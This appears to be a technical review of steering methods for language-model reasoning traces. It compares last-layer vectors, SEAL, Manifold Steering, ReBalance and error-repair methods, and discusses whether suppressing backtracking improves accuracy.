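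They then left the vector out and put "To" at the end of each prompt. The untrained model gained 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of what the last-layer vector had added. The word probably commits the model to an opening such as "To solve this problem, we need to", and every later token follows from that opening. Vectors trained on a second dataset also made "To" more likely.

In Llama, no token aligned strongly with the vector. The highest cosine similarities were 0.12 for "final" and 0.11 for "Step", and the vector's main effect was to make "Step" more likely at the start. At temperature zero, using "Step" as a prefix worked better than the vector. A plausible reason, suggested by Sinii and colleagues, is that the prefix affects only the opening, whereas the vector keeps making the same tokens more likely at every later step.

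A vector added at the penultimate layer works through a different mechanism, with an attention block and an MLP block still ahead of it. When Sinii and colleagues added Qwen's penultimate vector after both blocks instead, accuracy fell to about the level of the last-layer vector. When they added the vector between the two blocks, so that it skipped attention but passed through the MLP, it kept more than half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama.

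In Qwen, the rest of the gain came through a single attention head, but not because the head looked at different tokens. A head outputs a weighted average of information from earlier positions, with weights a₁, a₂, … that sum to 1. If every position carries the same extra vector s, the average is

Σ aᵢ(xᵢ + s) = Σ aᵢxᵢ + s

so s comes out unchanged whatever the weights are. The head only passes a fixed vector on to the MLP. A new vector that they trained directly between attention and MLP did at least as well in Qwen (38.8%), and equally well in Llama.

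The MLP matters because it is nonlinear. Suppose a simplified unit outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the vector adds 1 to x. The output rises by 1 where x was 2 but stays at 0 where x was −3. The same vector can therefore have an effect in some contexts and none in others, which a last-layer vector cannot do. In Qwen, the penultimate-layer vector still promoted "To" at the start, but later in the solution it also favoured new lines, Python comment markers, and words such as "calculations" over "solution". Sinii and colleagues suggest that this may keep the model from ending too early.

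In their earlier study, *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained vectors at all layers together. On GSM8K, this raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same as training all weights. A small mathematics model from the Qwen family rose from 29.3% to 79.9%, compared with 86.5% from full training and 85.4% from LoRA, which trains a small correction to the weight matrices and can therefore respond to the input.

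Under the logit lens, the Llama vector at layer 2 aligned with programming terms and names, the one at layer 17 with words such as "correctness" and "precision", and the one at layer 30 with "because", "therefore" and "however". The study notes that the logit lens ignores what later layers do to a vector. The layer 30 result is the most reliable of the three because only one layer follows it.

Connecting words are not helpful in themselves. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes a model adapted only by a learned bias on its token scores, the same kind of change that a last-layer vector makes. The bias lowers the scores of "However", "Therefore" and remnants of web markup, because these tokens tended to accompany rambling solutions.

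### A few tokens can redirect a trace

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, provide evidence that a small number of tokens often determine how a trace goes, which may help explain why one opening word can be worth ten points. They had a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, solve mathematics problems and compared its next-token probabilities at each position with those of a much larger reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. The two models disagreed markedly on about 8% of the tokens. The sharpest disagreements clustered about a twentieth of the way into the response, where the base model settles on a plan.

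In the main experiment, the larger model chose the next token wherever disagreement was high, and the small model continued from there. These are the results, averaged over six benchmarks, with accuracy for single attempts and for the best of eight attempts:

| Who chooses the tokens | Accuracy | At least one of eight attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| Small base model alone | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Larger model chooses about 4%, where the two disagree | 29.1% | 61.4% |
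| Larger model chooses 25%, at random | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| Larger model chooses the first 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| Reasoning version of the small model | 43.4% | 64.1% |

Shen and colleagues report that the 4% intervention closes 91% of the gap to the small model's reasoning version on the eight-attempt measure. By ordinary accuracy, it closes only about 53%.

The experiment shows that changing tokens without altering any activations can greatly improve reasoning, so a last-layer method could help in principle. But changing 4% of the tokens in the right places helped more than changing a quarter of them in the wrong places, even when that quarter included the whole opening. A fixed bias can't select the right places, nor can it use the whole problem to determine which token to put there, as the larger model does.

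The same word can also introduce different kinds of reasoning. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found a small set of features inside a reasoning model that make "wait" more or less likely. Depending on which features were changed, the model started over, recalled earlier knowledge, expressed uncertainty or double-checked a result. A bias at the last layer can make "wait" more likely, but the reasoning after it depends on activations that the bias has not changed. This agrees with Ward and colleagues' finding that vectors from later layers raised the score of "wait" directly but steered less well than the one from layer 10.

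### Choosing among the middle layers

One way to choose a better layer than the last for a fixed vector is to find where the relevant activations are easiest to tell apart. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* for eight kinds of reasoning operation, including breaking a problem into parts, recalling a formula, deduction and arithmetic. They had GPT-5 label passages in traces from three models, and trained probes on the activations at each layer. In all three models, the operations were easiest to tell apart in the middle layers.

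Vocabulary alone doesn't account for the separation. In Qwen3-8B, the probes scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a classifier that saw only the words scored 0.85. Jeong and colleagues also followed individual tokens that occur in several kinds of operation. The activations for such a token were mixed together across operations in early layers, separated by operation in the middle and later layers, and became more mixed again at the final layer. The mixing at the final layer would make sense if that layer mainly prepares the next token, although the study didn't examine why it happens.

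These results are more about what the model is doing than whether it does it correctly. The probes scored 0.955 on passages with factual errors and 0.971 on error-free passages from the same traces. A middle-layer direction for deduction therefore represents false deductions nearly as well as valid ones. Jeong and colleagues did not try to steer with their directions.

Other measurements favour the middle less clearly. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) chose layers by how well they separated valid from invalid syllogisms, and these were usually in the second or third quarter of the network. But in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which covers truthfulness, sentiment and whether a model knows an answer, probes worked almost equally well at every layer from three eighths of the depth upwards, with scores varying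 by at most 0.04. In such cases, probe accuracy can rule out the early layers but hardly distinguishes between the rest.

Separation can still shorten the search for a layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks layers by a separation score and steers only at the top of the ranking. For vectors averaged over all the tokens of a response, the top-ranked layer alone came close to the best layer from a full search. Vectors taken only from the prompt or the last token required trying the top three.

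A full search can also mislead if it reuses one vector at different layers. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) measured how often models switched between ethical frameworks, such as duties and consequences, in traces about moral dilemmas. Probes identified the current framework best at layer 63 of 81 in a Llama model and layer 17 of 81 in a Qwen model. The researchers computed a steering vector at each model's best probe layer and applied it at 14 different layers. The estimated reduction in switching was largest at layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen, far from the layers where the probes did best.

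Huang and colleagues' sweep shows how well one direction transfers to other layers, and they warn against using it to judge where steering works. They estimated the direction's effect at each layer from a probe at that layer, without running the rest of the model. A direction that suits layer 63 may also represent something else at layer 6. Sinii and colleagues found evidence of this problem in Qwen, where the shift from layer 14 was almost orthogonal to the vector that worked at layer 26. A fair comparison needs a new vector for each layer, which both Sinii's group and Venhoff's used.

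### Last-layer changes in models with long traces

The comparison by Sinii and colleagues is a limited guide to wrong turns. They trained the vectors for accuracy and did not count false steps, abandoned answers or loops. They also did not test a long-trace reasoner, since Qwen had room for about 4,000 tokens and Llama is an ordinary chat model. The first-word effect in particular may not carry over to reasoning models, which have already learned a regular way to open their traces and so may gain less from a better first token.

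The closest comparison in long-trace models comes from Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*. Their models included two Qwen reasoners that DeepSeek distilled from R1. They first improved a model by reinforcement learning, then froze the original and trained vectors to make it imitate the improved version. Training one vector for each selected layer recovered more than 85% of the improvement on most tasks.

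Vectors trained at one layer at a time worked well at low and middle layers but worse near the output. LoRA and full retraining of a single layer worked at all depths, so late layers can produce the improvement if the change is more than a constant vector. A weaker training signal doesn't explain the late vectors' worse results, because their gradients were about as large as those in the early layers.

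Cai and colleagues then let the strength of the push depend on the activation. In its simplest form, the change is

h′ = h + g(h)·u

where u is a fixed direction and g(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that a small trained function computes at each token. This improved results at all four late positions they tested. A control with as many trained numbers but a constant strength did not reproduce the improvement. At low and middle layers, the learned strengths spread over the whole range. Near the output, they gathered close to 0 and 1, so the push was either almost off or almost fully on.

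This supports the derivation's explanation that a push near the output must itself vary with context, because few layers remain that could adapt a constant push. However, the test measured how well the model imitated its improved version, not how often it took wrong turns. Some of the late positions also had layers above them.

Late-layer steering can also make a model fail on problems that it already solves, as Yuan and Vlachos (2026) show with a logic test in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. A small Llama model accepted every inference, including the one from "Alice is married to Bob" to "Alice is married to Alice". Yuan and Vlachos built a vector from the difference between successes and failures and added it at layer 13 of 16. Applying it only to the types of problem that the model got wrong raised accuracy on them to 100%, but applying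 it to problems that the model already handled lowered accuracy on those from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called valid inferences contradictions.

The vector had mostly raised the score of the label "contradiction". Adding a bias directly to that label's score had the same effect as the vector on three other reasoning tests. The late layer was only part of the cause. The model got contradictions right only when it wrote that label, so any difference between its successes and failures would include the label. Steering at an early layer didn't repair the model's logic either, because the effect was weak and unspecific.

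Intervening at the end can also have advantages. *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (2025) tried to stop misleading context from biasing a model's choice between given options. Changing the hidden layers made the model's text collapse, so the study adjusted the final token scores instead, as a more stable target. As the derivation above shows, changes to these scores are more predictable because their effect on the next token follows from a formula and nothing else in the network changes. But the study only needed to correct one choice among a few labels. In a long reasoning trace, the same adjustment is applied thousands of times, and each token it alters becomes part of the text that the model continues.

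Several methods for long-trace models intervene at or near the last layer. RISE removes its reflection direction from the final layer's activations at the end of each step. If only the unembedding follows, this can change only which token opens the next step, but it still made reflection clearly rarer. The strength of the intervention varies with the context because RISE removes the activations' component along that direction instead of adding a constant vector.

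Other methods change the scores directly instead of using a vector. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) forbids 17 keywords, including "wait", "but" and "check", throughout the trace, which is the extreme case of a fixed bias. *CALM* (2026) makes the bias depend on the state of the reasoning. It prompts the model for a trial answer after each step, and starts penalizing words that introduce a new approach once several trial answers in a row agree.

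*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) removes "Wait" only where the model gives it a low probability, on the grounds that these are mostly places where the model would just confirm what it already has. With thresholds below 0.5, a distilled Qwen model wrote shorter answers and performed better. In the worked example, such a rule would remove "Wait" from the first context, where its probability is 0.24, but not from the second, where it is 0.84. The fixed bias takes more probability away from "Wait" in the second context than in the first.

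## Does suppressing backtracking and hesitation make the reasoning better?

A method that suppresses hesitation can make words such as "Wait" rarer, make traces shorter, or make more answers correct. Papers often present these as a single improvement, but each can happen without the others. One comparison in *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this. The researchers lowered the scores of words that introduce reflection, such as "wait", or transition (switching to another approach), such as "alternatively". These are the results for the 1.5-billion-weight distilled Qwen model on MATH-500 at temperature zero, with SEAL's own steering vector in the last row:

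| Intervention | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 4,526 |
| Penalty on transition words | 68.2% | 3,660 |
| Penalty on reflection words | 75.0% | 4,416 |
| Penalty on both | 76.6% | 3,340 |
| SEAL steering vector | 78.0% | 3,154 |

The penalty on transition words cut token use by 19% but hardly changed accuracy. The penalty on reflection words raised accuracy by 8 points but cut token use by only 2%. A model can also use fewer hesitation words without hesitating less. Under the penalties, the model wrote more reflection and transition steps, using phrases such as "let me double-check" that a penalty on single tokens doesn't catch.

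### SEAL

SEAL's vector targets whole steps. Chen and colleagues had the model solve 1,000 training problems from the MATH dataset, split the traces at blank lines, and sorted the steps by keyword into reflection, transition and execution (everything else). They then computed a difference of means from the activations at the line breaks:

S = (mean over execution steps) − (mean over reflection and transition steps)

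While the model writes, the program adds S at every such line break, at layer 20 of 28 for the two distilled Qwen models. The direction of steering matters. When the researchers tried a vector that weakens execution instead, the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.8% to 65.0%.

SEAL's largest gains came at temperature zero, and they shrank when the models sampled their tokens:

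| Model and temperature | Accuracy without SEAL | Accuracy with SEAL | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, temperature 0 | 67.0% | 78.0% | 30% |
| 1.5 billion weights, temperature 0.6 | 79.9% | 81.6% | 26% |
| 7 billion weights, temperature 0 | 85.8% | 89.4% | 21% |
| 7 billion weights, temperature 0.6 | 89.7% | 91.3% | 19% |

Sampling alone helped the smaller model more than SEAL did at temperature zero. Pipis and colleagues found that low temperatures make loops more common, so much of the 11-point gain probably came from breaking loops. Loops are one kind of wrong turn, but a little randomness also breaks them. The gains under sampling are a better guide to normal use. They were under two points on MATH-500, but on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they were 2.6 points for the smallest model and 6.6 for two larger ones. The vector came from mathematics problems,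 so some of what it captures carries over to code.

Shorter traces can also raise accuracy without improving the reasoning. A problem counts as wrong if the trace hits the token limit before the model answers, so a method can score better just by getting the model to answer sooner.

Chen and colleagues also varied the steering strength. Stronger steering kept reducing the number of reflection and transition steps, but accuracy was not always highest when there were fewest of them.

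### Manifold Steering

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined what happens at high strengths in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*. They sampled five responses to each of many mathematics questions and kept two groups of questions. In the redundant group, all five responses ran past 16,000 tokens and contained many hesitation words. In the concise group, all five stayed under 1,000 tokens and contained none. The difference between the groups' mean activations, scaled to length 1, gave a direction r, which they removed at every token and every layer with an adjustable strength α:

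h′ = h − α(h·r)r

Setting α = 1 removes the component. Values above 1 reverse it, so α = 1.5 turns a component of 4 into −2. In the 7-billion-weight distilled Qwen model, traces on MATH-500 got shorter as α rose, then levelled off, and beyond 1.5 grew almost back to their original length. The extra length did not come from renewed careful checking. When Huang, Chen and colleagues asked the steered model which power of 4 equals 8, it wrote a 1 followed by a long run of zeros.

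They attribute the breakdown to parts of r that are unrelated to overthinking. Using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, they found that ten directions accounted for over 70% of the variation in the activations. Their method, Manifold Steering, keeps only the part of r that lies within a small set of such directions. For example, if r = (0.8, 0.6) and the activations vary almost entirely along the first axis, the method keeps (0.8, 0). This cut tokens by up to 71% while maintaining or improving accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks.

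But the two groups differ in more than overthinking. The researchers took the activation at the end of the response for the redundant group, but at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, for the concise group. The direction therefore also separates the end of a very long trace from the start of one, and probably hard questions from easy ones. Projection is unlikely to remove these differences, because the principal components come from the same two groups and would capture any large difference between them.

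### ReBalance and the risk of thinking too little

*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) argues that constantly steering a model away from overthinking, without giving it a target, can go too far. In *Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) introduce ReBalance, a method that steers in both directions.

They define the two failures by imagining that the model has to answer after every step. Let s* be the first step from which its answers are all correct. A trace shows overthinking if it continues past s*, and underthinking if it stops at a wrong answer when further steps would have led to the right one.

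Nobody can check these conditions during generation without the answer key, so ReBalance uses the model's confidence as a substitute. If p₁, …, pₙ are the probabilities of the most likely token at each position in a step, the step's confidence is

c = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

ReBalance measures a step's confidence as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so a two-token step with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a confidence of 0.6. It also measures how much confidence varied over the last two steps. It treats low, unstable confidence as a sign of overthinking and high, stable confidence as a sign of underthinking. The steering vector v is the mean activation of the overthinking steps minus that of the underthinking steps. At the start of each new step, ReBalance subtracts a multiple of v if confidence is below a threshold, to encourage the model to commit, and adds a multiple if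 confidence is above it, to encourage exploration. The multiple grows as confidence moves further from the threshold.

Li, Tu and colleagues compared ReBalance with other methods on the 7-billion-weight distilled Qwen model. The keyword ban is the one from *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, and average tokens are in brackets:

| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% (3,699) | 89.2% (1,098) | 46.7% (11,923) |
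| Keyword ban | 86.8% (2,479) | 90.2% (806) | 50.0% (6,844) |
| SEAL | 90.6% (2,843) | 88.4% (811) | 43.3% (10,112) |
| Manifold Steering | 88.4% (2,239) | 87.6% (440) | 53.3% (8,457) |
| ReBalance | 92.6% (2,903) | 91.6% (912) | 53.3% (9,948) |

Every method shortened the traces on all three tests, but only ReBalance also raised accuracy on all of them. The AIME column is weak evidence because the contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. SEAL lowered this model's accuracy on five of the full set of six mathematics tests.

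ReBalance matched or beat the unsteered model in all 36 combinations of its four main models and nine benchmarks, which included science questions and programming. The gain on hard problems seems to depend on the push towards exploration. Li, Tu and colleagues set the limit that governs this push to zero and compared results on three tests. On OlympiadBench, the hardest of the three, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 43.9% to 39.4%, below the 41.2% it reached without steering. On the easier GSM8K, accuracy barely changed.

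In ReBalance's fixed-strength experiments, suppressing hesitation with a constant push towards commitment used fewer tokens but lowered accuracy, while a constant push towards exploration raised accuracy but made traces longer, by 147% in one case. ReBalance also can't distinguish a model that is confident and right from one that is confident and wrong, so it will sometimes encourage exploration where none is needed.

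### Is backtracking decorative?

Suppression often reduces accuracy only slightly, so backtracking may contribute little. *Backtracking is Decorative*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, defends this view. The researchers removed the internal signal that drives backtracking, which roughly halved the rate of backtracking and left accuracy unchanged. The result held in several model families, on mathematics and other reasoning tasks. The workshop listing contains only an abstract, without model names, sample sizes or margins of error.

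The researchers also mapped the mechanism in one model and describe four parts:

- a sensor;
- an evaluator, which represents whether the trace so far is correct;
- a gate, which combines the sensor and the evaluator;
- an actuator, which produces the word that starts the backtracking.

The base model already has the sensor, evaluator and actuator, and reinforcement learning adds the gate. The gate is spread over many directions in the residual stream. Neither a single steering vector, which changes activations along one direction, nor a low-rank intervention, which changes them along a few, was enough to recover it. Recovering the gate took a high-rank intervention, which changes activations along many directions at once.

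This would explain why the base-model vector that Ward and colleagues used made only the reasoning model backtrack, since the base model lacks the gate. It may also explain how one vector can change how much a model backtracks even though low-rank steering can't reproduce the gate. The vector may only strengthen or weaken the gate's input, which has an effect only if the gate is there.

The abstract also places the decision to backtrack before the model writes "Wait", and another set of experiments supports this. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, found backtracking in only 3 to 10% of the passages in reasoning traces, and it tended to come in runs. Features of the text predicted it fairly well, but linear probes on the activations did better, including at predicting that backtracking would begin in the next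 step. When set to give false alarms on 5% of other steps, the best probe caught 47% of the cases.

That is clear evidence of an internal state that precedes backtracking, but the probe would be an imprecise trigger. If backtracking followed 50 out of 1,000 steps, the probe would catch about 23 of those 50 and raise about 48 false alarms, so about two out of three alarms would be wrong. The probe also doesn't predict whether backtracking will help.

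The unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence than the title suggests. It shows that a large share of backtracking can be removed without a large loss of accuracy, but not that backtracking is "decorative". If backtracking rescues 4 out of 100 answers and spoils 2, halving it evenly would lose 2 rescues and prevent 1 spoiled answer, a net loss of 1 point. On a test of 500 problems with accuracy around 80%, the standard error of a single score is about 1.8 points, so an experiment of that size could easily miss the loss. If backtracking rescued and spoiled equally many answers, removing it would leave average accuracy the same but change which problems the model solves. The half of the backtracking that remained may also have included most of the useful part.

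### What happens when a trace contains a planted error

Ordinary traces on solvable problems may contain few errors that need repair, so it is hard to tell from them what backtracking is for. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) deliberately disrupted traces. They tested nine open models on 600 competition problems that all nine could solve, and on science and logic questions. They cut each model's own correct trace at one of five points, changed it there, and had the model continue eight times. The changes included a wrong reasoning step, a false mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia, each in a separate condition.

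The models usually recovered, and the larger ones almost always did. The strongest recovered more than 99% of the time, even after up to five wrong steps with free reasoning in between. Expressions of doubt increased sharply right after a disruption, then returned within about five sentences to their normal level, which is about 15% of sentences in undisturbed traces.

One change had the opposite effect. Another language model paraphrased the trace so far to make it more assertive without changing its content. The share of doubtful sentences fell to about 7% in the paraphrased text and stayed low, at about 8%, when the reasoning model continued the trace. When the paraphrase covered only the first tenth of the trace, four out of five models wrote traces that were about 60% shorter. Judged only by hesitation and length, this would look like a successful cure for overthinking, but accuracy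 dropped more consistently than after any other change, including planted errors.

Paraphrasing changes other things besides doubt, so the loss may have other causes. On the logic questions, von Recum and colleagues also tried adding the word "Wait" after each change, and measured the share of problems that the model solved in most of its eight attempts. Adding "Wait" raised this share by 3 points after an early paraphrase and by 20.5 points after an early switch to an unrelated topic. After a wrong step or a false fact, it raised the share by only about 1 point, perhaps because most models already recovered without help.

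Planted errors are probably easier to notice than a model's own, because a different language model wrote them and some were about another subject. In the ARBOR study's puzzle traces, the model's own checks missed most of its invalid derivations. High recovery from planted errors therefore shows that models can repair a trace, but it doesn't show that they usually do. A direct test of the "decorative" claim would plant errors while suppressing the internal signal. If the models still recovered, backtracking would matter much less than von Recum and colleagues infer.

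### Symptom, repair or habit

Backtracking appears least useful after the model has proposed an answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) classified each later reflection by its effect on the answer, across eight models. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what useful checking would do. But the analysis starts at the first proposed answer, so it leaves out any errors the model corrected before then.

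Traces that backtrack earlier are more often correct. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, scored how strongly each line reconsidered earlier work. At least 93% of correct traces contained a line that met a moderate threshold. In the 2024 problems, the first such line typically came about 2,000 words into correct traces and 3,000 words into wrong ones. A rule that treated any early backtracking as a failure would therefore mostly flag correct traces.

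Late, repeated backtracking is more likely to be a symptom. In the last twentieth of each 2024 trace, 4 to 5% of lines reached the moderate threshold when the trace was correct, compared with 21 to 25% when it was wrong. Wrong traces also averaged about 4.7 clusters of such lines, compared with about 1.8 in correct ones. These averages pool easy and hard problems, so part of the difference reflects difficulty. If the model keeps reconsidering because it can't solve the problem, suppressing the reconsideration saves tokens but doesn't supply the missing idea.

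The value of backtracking also depends on the task. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), backtracking hurt on factual questions and helped on counterfactual arithmetic, where the usual rules do not apply. Models that reason in vectors instead of text offer another comparison, because they cannot write hesitation words out of habit. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) counts backtracking only when such a model settles on one answer and later switches permanently to another. This happened in 32% of cases. Accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest, and 52% of the switches led to the correct answer. These results are much better than those for reflections in text, but the definition excludes every check that leaves the answer unchanged.

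If early backtracking is more often repair and late backtracking more often habit, suppressing it late should cost less. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of this by adding their confidence direction at every token, either from the start or only after 5,000 tokens. Averaged over five benchmarks, with changes in accuracy in points:

| Model | From the start: accuracy | Tokens saved | After 5,000 tokens: accuracy | Tokens saved |
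|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −2.3 | 15.2% | −0.7 | 7.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.4 | 8.4% | +0.4 | 3.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | −1.2 | 20.0% | −0.7 | 10.4% |

Delaying the steering avoided much of the loss but gave up about half of the savings or more. On the AIME problems alone, Olmo's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8% with steering from the start, but only to 79.2% with the delay. The distilled model did worse with the delay, falling from 63.3% to 60.8% with steering from the start and to 58.3% with the delay. With 30 problems and four attempts at each, the gap between those two results is only three attempts, so it may be chance. A fixed delay is also a crude way to separate backtracking that repairs errors from backtracking out of habit, since 5,000 tokens is past the end of most GSM8K traces but less than halfway through a typical AIME trace.

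## Can steering turn a wrong step into a right one?

Less backtracking can keep a model from abandoning a right answer, but it doesn't repair a false step, such as taking 20% of the wrong price in the shirt problem. To repair it, steering has to make the right premise more likely at that point in the trace and leave correct steps unchanged. Four methods from 2026 raised accuracy by intervening where a trace seems to be going wrong. Three other 2026 studies located errors inside the model, but steering there damaged right answers about as readily as it repaired wrong ones.

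### Choosing a better next step

Replacing a single sentence in a trace can change the final answer from wrong to right, or the reverse. *Characterizing and Mitigating Reasoning Drift in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links failures to how a trace moves from one kind of step to another, and introduces Reasoning-Aware Activation Steering (RAAS) to influence these moves.

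According to a summary on Papernotes, a site with unofficial notes on research papers, the researchers used mathematics traces with 100 alternative continuations for every step, each marked as a success or a failure. They labelled each step with one of eight functions, such as setting up the problem, planning, computing, handling uncertainty and checking. Alternatives to an early step flipped the outcome more than 47% of the time, much more often than alternatives to later steps. Failing traces tended to go straight from the question to a plan without setting up the problem, and to skip steps that deal with uncertainty.

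For each move from function i to function j, the researchers computed a steering vector

v(i→j) = mean of (activation of the better step − activation of the worse step)

where the better step led to success and the worse one to failure. This gives up to 72 vectors. As the model writes, the program compares each token's activation with two averages for every possible move, one from healthy moves and one from failing moves. If the activation has a higher cosine with the failing average, the program adds the vector for that move, multiplied by this cosine. With cosines of 0.6 to the failing average and 0.5 to the healthy one, it adds 0.6 × v(i→j). With the two figures swapped, it adds nothing.

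The table shows accuracy for two models distilled from R1. CAA (contrastive activation addition) is steering with a difference of means.

| Model and method | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unsteered | 82.5% | 35.0% | 25.6% | 50.5% |
| Llama 8B, CAA | 85.1% | 45.0% | 30.0% | 52.5% |
| Llama 8B, RAAS | 87.6% | 55.6% | 31.7% | 55.5% |
| Qwen 14B, unsteered | 93.7% | 54.4% | 26.7% | 55.6% |
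| Qwen 14B, RAAS | 95.6% | 62.5% | 36.7% | 57.6% |

These are the largest gains that any of the four methods achieved on standard benchmarks. The biggest was about six of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. The same model gained about two problems on AIME 2025.

The choice of vector matters. Picking either the starting function or the target function at random left accuracy only slightly above the unsteered model's, and picking both at random did severe damage. Models steered with RAAS set up the problem before planning more often and were more likely to express uncertainty, whereas SEAL gained accuracy by suppressing reflection. RAAS therefore seems to work by getting the model to choose a better kind of step early, rather than by correcting a step it has already written. Papernotes also lists late failures as hard for the method to correct.

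### Returning a trace to its usual path

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) treat the activations at successive steps as points along a path. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct begin every step with a marker such as "Step 1:" and recorded the activation just before each marker. On GSM8K, the early parts of the path looked nearly the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. Later parts differed enough for a classifier to predict the outcome before the model gave its answer.

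They measured this prediction by ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen correct trace above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. Features from late steps reached 0.87 at the best layer, while those from the first two steps averaged 0.63. The number of steps alone gave 0.65, so length explains only a little of the signal. But the classifier transferred poorly, scoring 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.60 on GSM8K answers that the model wrote in its own format.

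To steer, Sun and colleagues compressed the activations to a few dimensions and averaged them over correct traces, which gave a typical position μⱼ for each step j. If zⱼ is the current trace's position, the program computes

δⱼ = ‖zⱼ − μⱼ‖ and Dⱼ = δ₁ + … + δⱼ₋₁

and moves the activation towards μⱼ if either number exceeds a threshold. The first detects a sudden departure and the second a gradual one. These are the results on GSM8K, grouped by the number of steps in the unsteered solution:

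| Steps | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 50.0% | 97.9% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 18.8% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 85.9% | 84.7% | 27.7% | 94.1% |
| 5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 16.7% | 96.4% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 83.0% | 33.3% | 99.2% |
| 7 | 67.7% | 75.4% | 28.6% | 97.7% |
| 8 | 77.4% | 74.2% | 14.3% | 91.7% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the method works best on long chains of reasoning. Their results on six-step problems support this, since the percentages imply that steering corrected about 14 wrong answers and made 1 right answer wrong, which is unlikely to be chance. But the same calculation over all seven groups gives about 49 answers corrected and 36 made wrong out of some 1,245 problems, a net gain of around one percentage point. Most problems had five steps or fewer, and on those the method made slightly more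 answers wrong than it corrected.

They also tried inserting a new "Step" marker whenever the classifier predicted failure. This corrected 26 of the 90 wrong answers that the classifier had flagged, but made 14 right answers wrong.

### Correcting or switching off attention heads

*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (Li, Guruprasad and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAGS, a method that corrects the output of one or a few attention heads before it reaches the residual stream.

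The researchers sampled several solutions to each training problem and kept the problems with at least one right and one wrong solution. For every head and problem, they subtracted the average output over right solutions from the average over wrong ones. Because both averages come from the same problem, features of its topic and difficulty largely cancel. They then found the few directions in which these differences are largest and called them the error subspace.

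If a is the head's current output, μ its average over correct traces, and P the projection onto the error subspace, the program checks the size of P(a − μ). Above a threshold set from correct traces, it replaces a with

a′ = a − αP(a − μ)

Suppose μ = (1, 1), a = (4, 3), and the error subspace is the first axis. The deviation from the mean is (3, 2), and its component in the error subspace is (3, 0). With α = 1, the corrected output is (1, 3). The second coordinate stays the same because the correction changes nothing outside the error subspace.

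The method raised accuracy on all four tests, two in mathematics and two in programming (HumanEval and MBPP), for both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the small Gemma 4 model:

| Test | Llama, unsteered | Llama, MAGS | Gemma, unsteered | Gemma, MAGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 47.8% | 53.0% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| GSM8K | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.9% | 91.3% |
| HumanEval | 56.1% | 60.4% | 56.0% | 60.4% |
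| MBPP | 56.2% | 57.4% | 58.7% | 60.4% |

A method that always pushes heads along a fixed probe direction did about as well on math with Gemma, scoring 64.6% on MATH-500 and 91.3% on GSM8K, but it lowered Gemma's accuracy on HumanEval's coding problems to 46.3%. Correcting a head only when it has drifted may therefore matter most for code, where one misplaced token can make a program fail.

The individual gains are uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals with and without MAGS overlap in every comparison. For Llama on MATH-500, two of the six settings tested gave the 53.0% in the table, and the other four gave between 49.2% and 50.2%. A user who couldn't tune the method on the test itself might gain closer to two points than five.

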